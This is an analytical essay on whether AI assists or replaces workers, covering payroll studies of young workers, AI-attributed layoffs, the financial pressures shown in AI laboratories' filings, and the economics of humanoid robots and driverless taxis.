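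Programming is the best-documented case of a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise, though developers under such an order have some reason to inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some step other than writing code, perhaps review, testing or deciding what to build, still limits output.

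The order in which work is done affects how much of it a firm gives to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues treat a job as a sequence of steps and find that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to one another. Jobs whose AI-suited steps are scattered among the others use AI less. One likely reason is that a person can check the result of five consecutive AI steps once, but must take over and hand back repeatedly when the five are spread out. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person does better because AI does the steps on either side. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) applies similar reasoning to teams. When members' efforts depend more on one another, the firm is more likely to replace the first worker in the sequence and less likely to replace the last.

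Some customers also pay to deal with a person. Drago and Laine expect most white-collar work to disappear, except in industries that rely on prestige and personal relations. They think this reliance protects senior staff but not new recruits.

Another argument for assistance is that cheaper work creates more work. David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this case in a May 2026 essay that dismissed the "AI job apocalypse" as fantasy. He has an investor's view. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, notes that the firm has put billions into AI companies that would suffer if the public came to see AI as a job-killer. George's examples are still real. By his count, about one million bookkeepers lost their jobs to the spreadsheet, while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million.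 The bookkeepers who lost their jobs did not necessarily become analysts.

George's argument requires sales to rise sharply when prices fall. If AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a product, employment holds up only if customers buy twice as much. If wages make up half of the product's cost, halving the labour cuts the cost by only a quarter, so sales would have to double in response to a price cut of a quarter. The flat downloads that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found are a bad sign for this argument in software, although new products may take years to find users.

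### Young workers in exposed jobs

If pyramid replacement has begun, it should appear in the hiring of young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in records from the American payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

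Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Hiring of young workers slowed more in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones, while separation rates fell in both, so firing does not explain the drop in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, classified by whether the request hands over a task or seeks help with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where they mostly seek help, it did not fall, and employment of workers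 over 40 rose. This fits the distinction between labour-replacing and labour-assisting AI better than any other evidence so far.

The paper does not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations already followed different paths around the pandemic. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. This could be because the market for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI, or because AI affects graduates more, since models are good at what universities teach. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), updated with data to early 2026, gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. In the occupations whose exposure grew most as models improved, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in three years, and the number of those without a bachelor's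 degree fell by about 15%.

Danish evidence points the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after its release, they could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

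That seriously weakens the case that AI caused the decline, since the firms that use AI should be the ones cutting back. But AI could still be a cause. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the two groups differed less in their use of AI than their labels imply. A firm that has not adopted AI may stop hiring because it expects to adopt it later. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before agents could complete long tasks on their own.

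In the Danish survey, about 8% of chatbot users at workplaces without an AI initiative, and 17% at workplaces with one, had taken on tasks that did not exist before, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. The new tasks are a form of reinstatement, but they arose within existing jobs and are little evidence of whether displaced people will find new jobs.

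### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of that month's total, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). They blamed it for 54,836 in all of 2025. Until recently, technology companies accounted for most of the cuts attributed to AI. Consumer-goods makers and insurers joined them in November, and Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

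The monthly figures vary widely because they depend on a few large companies. *AI Layoffs Reach Record Pace* (Puri, 2026) reports that cuts attributed to AI reached 38,579 in May and then fell sharply for three months. Announced cuts of all kinds are down 41% from 2025. In the week of Thanksgiving, 181,000 Americans filed first claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Unemployment was 4%.

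Employers have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. In a December 2025 survey of a thousand American hiring managers, 59% admitted to emphasising AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because it is received better than financial trouble. iG's *Demissões na conta da IA* (2026), which reports the survey, separates employers who have already automated the work from those who expect to and those who cut staff to pay for AI. Challenger's count combines all three groups. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) suggests that many employers have not automated the work, since some of the executives who see no gain are cutting jobs anyway. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analysts Lightcast, told Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that mass replacement is not visible in the labour data.

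The count may also miss many job losses. Layoffs anger the public, so managers prefer words like "delayering", and many never announce a cut because they don't refill posts. Mint's *Corporate-speak is masking the impact of AI on job losses* (2026) gives the example of Wells Fargo, where headcount fell by about 8% in a year under a chief executive who had promised to use attrition "as our friend". Drago and Laine predict attrition, which would show up in payroll records but not in announcements.

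### Block, Klarna and the firms that rehired

The clearest large case is Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, and told shareholders that smaller teams could do more with AI. Six months later he said the company was shipping products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

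Block's results so far look good for its owners. Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026) puts the restructuring charges at $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each job cut. Gross profit in the third quarter was $3.2 billion, 22% higher than a year earlier, while spending on product development fell by 11%, to $636 million. That saves nearly $80 million a quarter, which alone would cover the charges in about six quarters. It is unclear whether AI made the cuts possible, because Block may have had more staff than it needed and we can't observe how it would have done had it kept them. Dorsey also has a commercial interest in saying AI did. In November, less than a week after reports of a second round of layoffs, he launched Builderlab, a platform through which other companies can copy Block's way of working.

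The case for replacing workers can weaken after a company has acted on it, as happened at Klarna, the Swedish payments company. In February 2024 Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, the work of 700 agents. By May 2025 it was recruiting people for customer service again, and that September its chief executive admitted to Reuters that the strategy had focused too much on cutting costs. A company can easily count the conversations an assistant handles, but the effects of handling them badly take longer to appear in its figures.

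It is hard to tell how common such reversals are. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reports that 52% of American and British workers have encountered colleagues returning after AI displaced them, often with demands for higher pay. Many workers can encounter the same case, so the figure does not measure how often replacement fails. A firm that rehires at a higher wage has learned that it underestimated the cost of mistakes, but it may try replacing workers again when a better model appears.

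### How much of the push is visible

The American payroll figures give a rough upper limit on the number of young workers' jobs missing because of AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them held jobs in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Those jobs would have needed to grow by another 21 percentage points to match the less exposed ones. Even if AI explains the entire gap, the missing jobs therefore amount to at most 1.2% of employment in the sample. If half of the gap reflects education instead, the figure is about 0.6%. The true figure could be even lower, because some young people who failed to get an exposed job will have taken a less exposed one, which widens the gap by raising employment in less exposed jobs.

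American employers lay off about 1% of their workers every month, or about 17 million people in eleven months. The 142,393 job cuts they announced and blamed on AI equal less than 1% of that total, and some won't happen for years.

Researchers have found measurable effects only from the first stage of pyramid replacement, the hiring freeze. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. None of these figures can show whether replacement pays over the longer run. That would require several years of accounts from firms that cut staff and from similar firms that did not, and Block made its cuts only ten months ago.

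## What pushes AI laboratories toward systems that do whole jobs

AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have less freedom than employers to wait a few years and see whether replacing people is profitable, because they have already promised to pay for computers. Anthropic described its position to investors in October 2026 in a Form S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. The S-1 and its amendment of 2 November give an unusually full account of how much a laboratory has to earn and how it hopes to earn it.

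### The bill comes before the customers

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. The laboratory also needs computers to run the model for its customers, and it has to order them years ahead because data centres take so long to build. It therefore signs contracts based on a guess about future demand. Anthropic's founders admitted to investors that their spending may look "irresponsibly large at first glance", according to NPR's *Anthropic is preparing to go public. A look at the company's plan* (2026).

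By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts. Nearly $450 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter's analysis. That is about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, which would be $68 billion a year at that rate.

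Anthropic cannot easily shrink this bill. In an earlier draft of the filing, the total was $518 billion, and the company owed about 80% of it whether or not customers used the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). But either Anthropic or Elon Musk's SpaceXAI can cancel their deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

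OpenAI is under more financial pressure. It has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and loses far more money than Anthropic. It ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

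Under contracts like these, idle computers are expensive. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much its customers use, while many of its costs are fixed, so the company gains when customers keep the computers busy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists the mismatch between revenue and costs among the risks in the filing. An agent that processes insurance claims overnight can use far more computing than a person who asks a chatbot a few questions, because it doesn't have to wait for someone to read each answer and ask the next question.

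### A lead of a few months

Customers mostly move on from old models, which makes it hard for a laboratory to grow into its commitments gradually. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail the paid ones by only about four months. Rivals also learn directly from the leading models. Anthropic thinks that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that these customers include laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

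Models at least six months old now bring Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue. A laboratory that released nothing for six months would have only models that old to sell. It would lose less than four-fifths of its revenue, since many customers who moved to a newer Claude would otherwise have kept using an older one. But six months is long enough for free alternatives to catch up with what the laboratory sells. Sales also respond quickly to releases. OpenAI's surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after GPT-6.2 got a lukewarm reception.

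Anthropic plans to have AI do its AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identifies this as the core of the company's business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his analysis of the filing. The plan, called "closing the loop", is for AI systems to improve their own successors, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that more code does not mean proportionately more finished software, so these figures probably overstate progress.

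An AI researcher has to choose experiments, run them for days, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to do next. A system that could do all this unsupervised could probably learn most office jobs as well. Rivalry to automate AI research could therefore give a laboratory the means to replace accountants, even if nobody there set out to do so.

### From software budgets to wages

Selling ordinary software would barely cover these bills. If OpenAI's $750 billion is spread over the five years to 2030, it comes to $150 billion a year. Adding Anthropic's $106 billion a year, the two companies owe about $256 billion a year for computing. The whole cybersecurity industry, one of the larger software markets, is worth about $302 billion this year by an estimate that Anthropic cites. The two laboratories would have to capture most of a market that size just to pay for computing, while competing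 with established software companies for the same customers.

The market for labour is far larger. The founders of Mechanize made this central to their pitch when they announced the company, which builds simulated workplaces where AI agents learn office work by trial and error, including long tasks with interruptions and no clear measure of success. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the potential market "absurdly large", since American workers earn around $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide around $60 trillion. They were betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary work rather than from a few brilliant scientific systems.

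On their figures, a small share of wages would pay for the computers. But a laboratory receives only part of the wage of a worker its AI replaces. In the earlier invoice example, the firm cut $480,000 in wages and paid $50,000 for the AI, so the supplier got about a tenth. If all of the laboratories' revenue came from replacing workers in the United States on those terms, employers would have to stop paying the share of American wages shown in the last column of the table.

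| | Computing bill per year | Share of US wages | Share of world wages | US wages replaced, if laboratories receive a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $106 billion | 0.59% | 0.18% | 5.9% |
| OpenAI | $150 billion | 0.83% | 0.25% | 8.3% |
| Both | $256 billion | 1.42% | 0.43% | 14.2% |

Anthropic's 5.9% is equivalent to nearly 18 million jobs at $60,000 each, far above anything in the payroll data. The laboratories don't need to replace workers on this scale, because their customers are spread around the world and many buy AI to assist their staff or for private use. But the laboratories also have to pay salaries, electricity and other costs on top of the contracts.

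Some investors also measure the market by the wages paid for the work AI could do. Alex Brunicki of the venture capital firm Backed VC told Fortune (2026) that Claude's coding could count as replacing people's work from start to finish, so the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The technology journalist Casey Newton told NPR that Anthropic could plausibly be valued in the trillions if it could expand into many other industries and perhaps automate entire jobs. Shareholders who paid a price that assumes this have reason to want it to happen.

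OpenAI's charter, written long before the company had these bills, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition describes an ability, so a company could in principle sell such a system as an assistant. But in Gans and Goldfarb's model of bottlenecks, a person who is no better than the machine at any task adds nothing, so an employer would have little reason to pay for both.

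### How much assistance can earn

Anthropic describes its own market more gently. It values the work of the world's knowledge workers, who mainly handle information, at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and says AI could make them "meaningfully more productive", according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. The figure is the value of the work, not a sales forecast. The gentle wording may be tact, since technology executives have long promised to "augment" workers. In The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job*, a reporter who had heard that promise for years remarked that most of the executives at least "had the decency to lie".

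The customer stories in Anthropic's S-1 mostly describe AI helping workers rather than replacing them. According to Cabot Wealth, PayPal's sales staff each saved 45 minutes a week, lawyers using the legal AI product Legora recovered 4.3 hours, and staff at the International Rescue Committee saved about an hour and a half. Anthropic chose these stories, and a company has little reason to advertise its customers' layoffs, so they may understate replacement, but they are still evidence that many customers pay for help.

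They also show why a laboratory might want to sell systems that do whole jobs, not just tools that help workers. Forty-five minutes is about 2% of a forty-hour week, worth roughly $1,100 a year for an employee on $60,000. An employer would pay no more than that for the tool, but might pay tens of thousands of dollars for one that did the whole job. The consulting firm Accenture has capped its Claude spending at $29 a month per employee, though staff can exceed the cap by charging the cost to a specific budget. At that price, Anthropic would need about 300 million users to cover its yearly computing bill.

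Programming is the important exception. Salesforce reported that each of its developers produced 151% more with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If that measure is sound, the tool adds the output of about one and a half developers for each developer who uses it, so assistance can be worth more than a salary. Most of Anthropic's business so far is in writing software, according to NPR. Much of its revenue may come from AI that makes highly paid people more productive, which weakens the claim that laboratories already depend on replacing workers.

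OpenAI also expects to earn a lot outside the workplace. In early 2026 it projected that consumers would bring in around $150 billion of its roughly $280 billion in revenue in 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). ChatGPT also carries advertising. But this autumn neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected, and the company has been pushing hard to sell its coding and office products to businesses.

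An AI laboratory can profit without its customers dismissing anyone. In the invoice example, it receives $50,000 whether the firm keeps two clerks or all ten. The laboratory gains when its AI does more of the work with less supervision. The employer decides what to do about the staff, but replacing them becomes easier as the AI can do more of the job unsupervised.

### "Someone less careful will"

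A person who dislikes these consequences may still build the technology, reasoning that if careful people refuse, someone less careful will do it. Anthropic began from a similar idea. Its seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they set up their own company in 2021 because they wanted one that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they believed they could not lead the field on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later hoped that the company's size would help him influence the industry's direction, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025).

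An example with invented numbers shows why this persuades well-meaning people. Suppose a founder thinks rivals have a 95% chance of building a very powerful system without her, and that if they do, the chance of a disaster is 20%. If she stays out, the chance of disaster is therefore 19%. If she joins, someone will certainly build the system, but she expects her influence to cut the chance of disaster to 15%. On these numbers, she should join, even though she would prefer that nobody built it.

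The calculation depends on two beliefs that are hard to check. If her arrival makes the others hurry and raises the chance of disaster above 19%, she should have stayed out. She may also be wrong to think that she is more careful than the people she would displace. Several founders can each believe this about themselves and all build as a result. Commercial pressure can also weaken the care that justified joining. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them. According to The State of AI, a departing employee named Coxon said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

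The reasoning is much weaker as a defence of replacing workers. A careful laboratory may prevent harm by making its model refuse to help design a weapon, but a claims handler replaced by its AI is just as unemployed as one replaced by a careless laboratory's. A laboratory can still argue that refusing to sell such systems would save no jobs, because employers would buy from someone else. With free models about four months behind, this is largely right about any single laboratory. It does not excuse every choice the laboratory makes, since it can still decide whether to design its products around a person who stays in the work.

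Mechanize's founders need this excuse less, because they think automating all work would be good. They also argue, in the essay on technology's fixed course, that it would happen anyway. But their prediction about wages changed within months. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that in April 2025 co-founder Tamay Besiroglu answered critics by predicting that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in the work AI cannot do. That October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote in *Life after work* that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to live, but leave most people much better off through other income such as investments. A clerk with no investments would then depend on what the government chose to pay.

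In 2025 Amodei gave one of the starkest warnings about jobs, predicting that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar positions, while selling the technology that may do it. Anthropic told its investors to expect economic disruption like that of earlier technologies but "greater in magnitude", and committed $200 million to studying it with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Such warnings can advertise the power of the product, but they may also be sincere, and they give governments notice. A laboratory gives up much less by issuing a warning than by withdrawing a product.

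Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so company law does not oblige it to put profit first. It must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amodei has called for a coordinated slowdown, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

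### Falling prices and doubtful investors

Wages set an upper limit on what a laboratory can charge, and competition keeps the price far below it. When several models can do a job equally well, customers can choose the cheapest. The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures in Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Most of the gain from cheaper AI therefore goes to the firms that use it and, if those firms compete, to their customers.

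Low prices do not necessarily weaken the push toward replacement. If the price halves, a laboratory has to sell twice as much work to cover the same fixed costs, so it has more reason to want AI that can run all day without supervision. The best models also still earn far more than the rest. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. According to NPR, Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of Claude sales, before the cost of developing the next model.

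Investors have become less confident that customers will buy enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI had brought American companies outside technology "zero financial payoff". In early December, news of OpenAI's missed target contributed to a fall in technology shares, and South Korea's main index lost 5.2% in a day, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. OpenAI has reduced the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it wanted. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price soon after the listing, but by early December they were 45% above it.

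A shortage of money could slow the laboratories down. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told colleagues earlier in the year that the company might struggle to pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster, according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* (2026). Less computing would mean later and weaker models. But a laboratory short of revenue would probably first try harder to sell to employers.

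Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is about to run out of money. If revenue stayed at its present level and computing bills arrived evenly, the more than $130 billion that OpenAI reports on its balance sheet would cover the gap between the two for about sixteen months. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough for about three and a half years even without the money from its share sale. The real periods are shorter because these estimates include only computing costs.

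## What pushes robot makers, and what slows them

AI labs can sell a replacement for office work because that work already happens on computers. Physical jobs, such as loading a lorry or wiring a car, require a body. Robot makers also compete for the money employers now spend on wages, but they have to build, repair and guarantee a separate machine for every sale.

### A price set against a wage

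As with AI for office work, the local wage limits what an employer will pay for a robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages are $30 an hour in a rich country and $6 in China. A robot costs $60,000, lasts three years and needs $12,000 of upkeep a year. It runs for two eight-hour shifts on 300 days a year, or 4,800 hours, at half a person's speed, so each year it does as much work as a person does in 2,400 hours. One person watches eight robots and steps in when one gets stuck, which takes 600 hours of that person's time a year for each robot.

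| Per robot, per year | Rich country | China |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $72,000 | $14,400 |
| Supervision | −$18,000 | −$3,600 |
| Upkeep | −$12,000 | −$12,000 |
| Gain | $42,000 | −$1,200 |
| Time to recover $60,000 | 17 months | never |

The employer in the rich country would pay up to $126,000 for this robot, which is what it would gain from using it for three years, while the Chinese employer would lose money on the robot even if it were free.

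In general, the yearly gain is

wH(s − 1/n) − u,

where w is the wage, H the hours the robot runs, s its speed compared with a person's, n the number of robots one person can supervise, and u the upkeep. The term in brackets matters most. If a person had to watch every two robots instead of every eight, s and 1/n would both be one half, and the robots would save nothing on wages in any country. An employer could still gain by hiring the supervisors in a poorer country and connecting them by video, but much of the saving would then come from cheap labour abroad.

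Renting makes the comparison with wages more direct. Over its three years, the robot in the rich country costs about $10.40 for each hour it runs, or $21 for the equivalent of an hour of a person's work. The market research firm IDC found in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that customers' acceptance of renting robots had doubled in a year.

### Why the robots look like people

Most factory robots are arms fixed to the floor, and the factory has to arrange the work around them. That pays when a line makes the same product for years, but not when a worker does many small tasks in different places. A human-shaped robot, or humanoid, is meant to use a person's height, reach and hands to take over an existing job without changes to the factory layout. In the model of the layoff trap, this would lower k, the cost of integration. The Chinese maker UBTech sells its new factory humanoid,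 the Walker S3, partly on the promise of easier integration. One person can unpack it and set it up without writing code, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*.

But a humanoid robot is far more complicated than many jobs require. Legs add little on a flat factory floor, and some makers have already dropped them. IDC expects shipments of humanoids on wheels to grow by about 120% a year until 2030, faster than shipments of full-size humanoids on two legs.

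A human appearance also sells robots for reasons unrelated to factory work. UBTech's share of world humanoid robot shipments rose to 19.8% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by a lifelike new series for reception desks and exhibitions, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

### Why makers want robots at work early

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Nobody has a comparable record of how hard to grip a plug or what to do when a box slips, so robot makers have to collect that data themselves. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company needs 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids practising tasks in an "Optimus Academy" to get enough data. The robots will start by watching people, according to *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026).

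More robots at work produce more data, better data make the robots useful to more customers, and larger production runs lower the cost of each robot, which helps sell more robots. A maker may therefore sell early robots at a loss, or keep them, to avoid falling behind a rival that already has thousands in use.

Tesla is paying for its early Optimus production itself. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla's third-quarter profit fell 43% from a year earlier to $787 million, partly because of spending on AI, self-driving and Optimus. If each robot cost $30,000 to build (an invented figure), 20,000 of them would cost $600 million, about three quarters of that profit. Tesla can afford this, with about $45 billion in cash and short-term investments. It has also stopped making two of its car models to free factory space in Fremont, California, for a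 line designed to build a million robots a year. Like an AI lab with a computing contract, Tesla now has an expensive asset that earns nothing until customers want what it produces.

Chinese makers have found buyers for robots that can't yet do much work. Unitree, known for robots that dance and do backflips, gets more of its humanoid revenue from research and education than from any other use. Its sales fund its growth, and the company is profitable. But robots that perform on stage yield little data about tasks like packing boxes, so these sales do more to lower the cost of motors than to develop the skills an employer would pay for.

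Even the effect on cost is hard to see so far. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan (about $89,000) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan ($25,000) in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. Its gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after production costs, fell from 87.67% to 63.18% over the same period. Those figures imply that the average production cost fell only 16%, from about 73,000 yuan to 61,000, even though the company had moved from a full-size robot to mostly smaller ones. Most of the fall in price therefore came out of Unitree's margin. Competition can push prices down further, but companies can't sell below cost for long.

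### The robots sold so far

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that two research firms counted 19,100 and 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint Research, the source of the 22,000 figure, puts shipments for the first nine months at more than 38,000.

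Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoid robots shipped worldwide. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) covers the first half of the year, when Shanghai-based AgiBot led with about 9,700 robots, followed by Unitree with about 7,000. The American makers Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Tesla started its high-volume line only in October and has not published a price or the number of robots it has built.

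Few of these robots do work that employers used to pay people for. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) classifies more than 60% of the first half's shipments as entertainment, research or data collection, and about 19% as service and guidance, such as greeting visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, up from before. TechNode puts industrial and commercial use above 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots rented to perform at shopping centres.

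By Counterpoint's figures, about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses in six months. If each worked like the robot in the payback example, together they would do the work of fewer than 5,000 full-time people. The true number must be much lower, because Counterpoint says factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage. It expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. AgiBot's robots load machines and assemble parts at two Chinese suppliers. The most advanced case may be in retail, where the Chinese maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan have moved their robot-run pharmacies from trials into daily operation.

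Shipment counts don't show how fast the robots work compared with people, or how often someone has to help them, on site or by remote control. Both figures are needed to work out the payback. According to IDC, makers and industrial customers are still testing cycle times and success rates. Demonstrations are a poor substitute, since Musk has complained that many humanoid videos show scripted routines that would fail in the real world. He has a motive to belittle competitors, but The Straits Times' *What is Unitree and why are China’s humanoid robot makers racing* also reports that humanoids struggle to do varied tasks for long periods without human intervention.

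### Hands, wear and batteries

Musk now expects to deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock jobs. He told investors that the robot's hands, durability and AI all need work first (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and a worn fingertip doesn't heal as skin does. Lambert notes that every humanoid maker faces these problems, and judges XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, and Boston Dynamics, owned by Hyundai, to be at least as far along as Tesla.

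Whether a robot pays for itself depends as much on its durability as on its skill. Musk has said Tesla must avoid making a robot that wears out after a month. If the robot in the example lasted one year instead of three, the employer in the rich country would lose $18,000 on it. UBTech makes robots with detachable arms and hands, which it says cuts repair time by 76%.

Batteries limit the hours over which an employer can spread a robot's price. If the robot in the example worked one shift a day instead of two, the employer would gain only $15,000 a year from it, even in the rich country, and it would wear out before it had paid for itself. Battery limits are easing faster than the other obstacles. The Walker S3 can work for up to eight hours at a stretch and change batteries in 30 seconds.

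Progress on the robots' AI is harder to predict. Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that current technology struggles to handle the unusual situations that arise in real workplaces. A robot that runs one cycle a minute and completes 99% of them would need help roughly every hour and forty minutes, and each stop can hold up the people working next to it.

Safety is another obstacle for robots meant to work among people. A factory can fence off a fixed arm and cut its power when somebody comes too close. A two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut, and a fence would defeat the purpose of building it in human shape.

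### Driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi is also a robot that replaces a paid worker, but it needs no hands and works on roads with lanes and signs. Tesla entered this business after Waymo, a sister company of Google that has carried passengers without a driver for years. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Tesla began using its purpose-built Cybercab for rides in Austin, Texas, in September 2026, and that its robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor by the end of that month. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is about what 67 full-time drivers cover in a year. But Tesla reports eightfold growth in the quarter, so the figure will soon be out of date.

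A taxi driver who earns $25 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour costs about $1.67 a mile. A robotaxi company saves that money, and can keep part of it as profit and use the rest to charge less than other taxis. It still has to pay for the car, cleaning, charging and staff who help stranded vehicles.

Tesla's cars also had a source of data that Optimus lacks, because drivers bought them to get around and the cars sent back data that improved the software. About 1.74 million customers now subscribe to a version that they must supervise as it drives, so people pay Tesla for AI that assists human labour and helps the company develop AI that replaces it.

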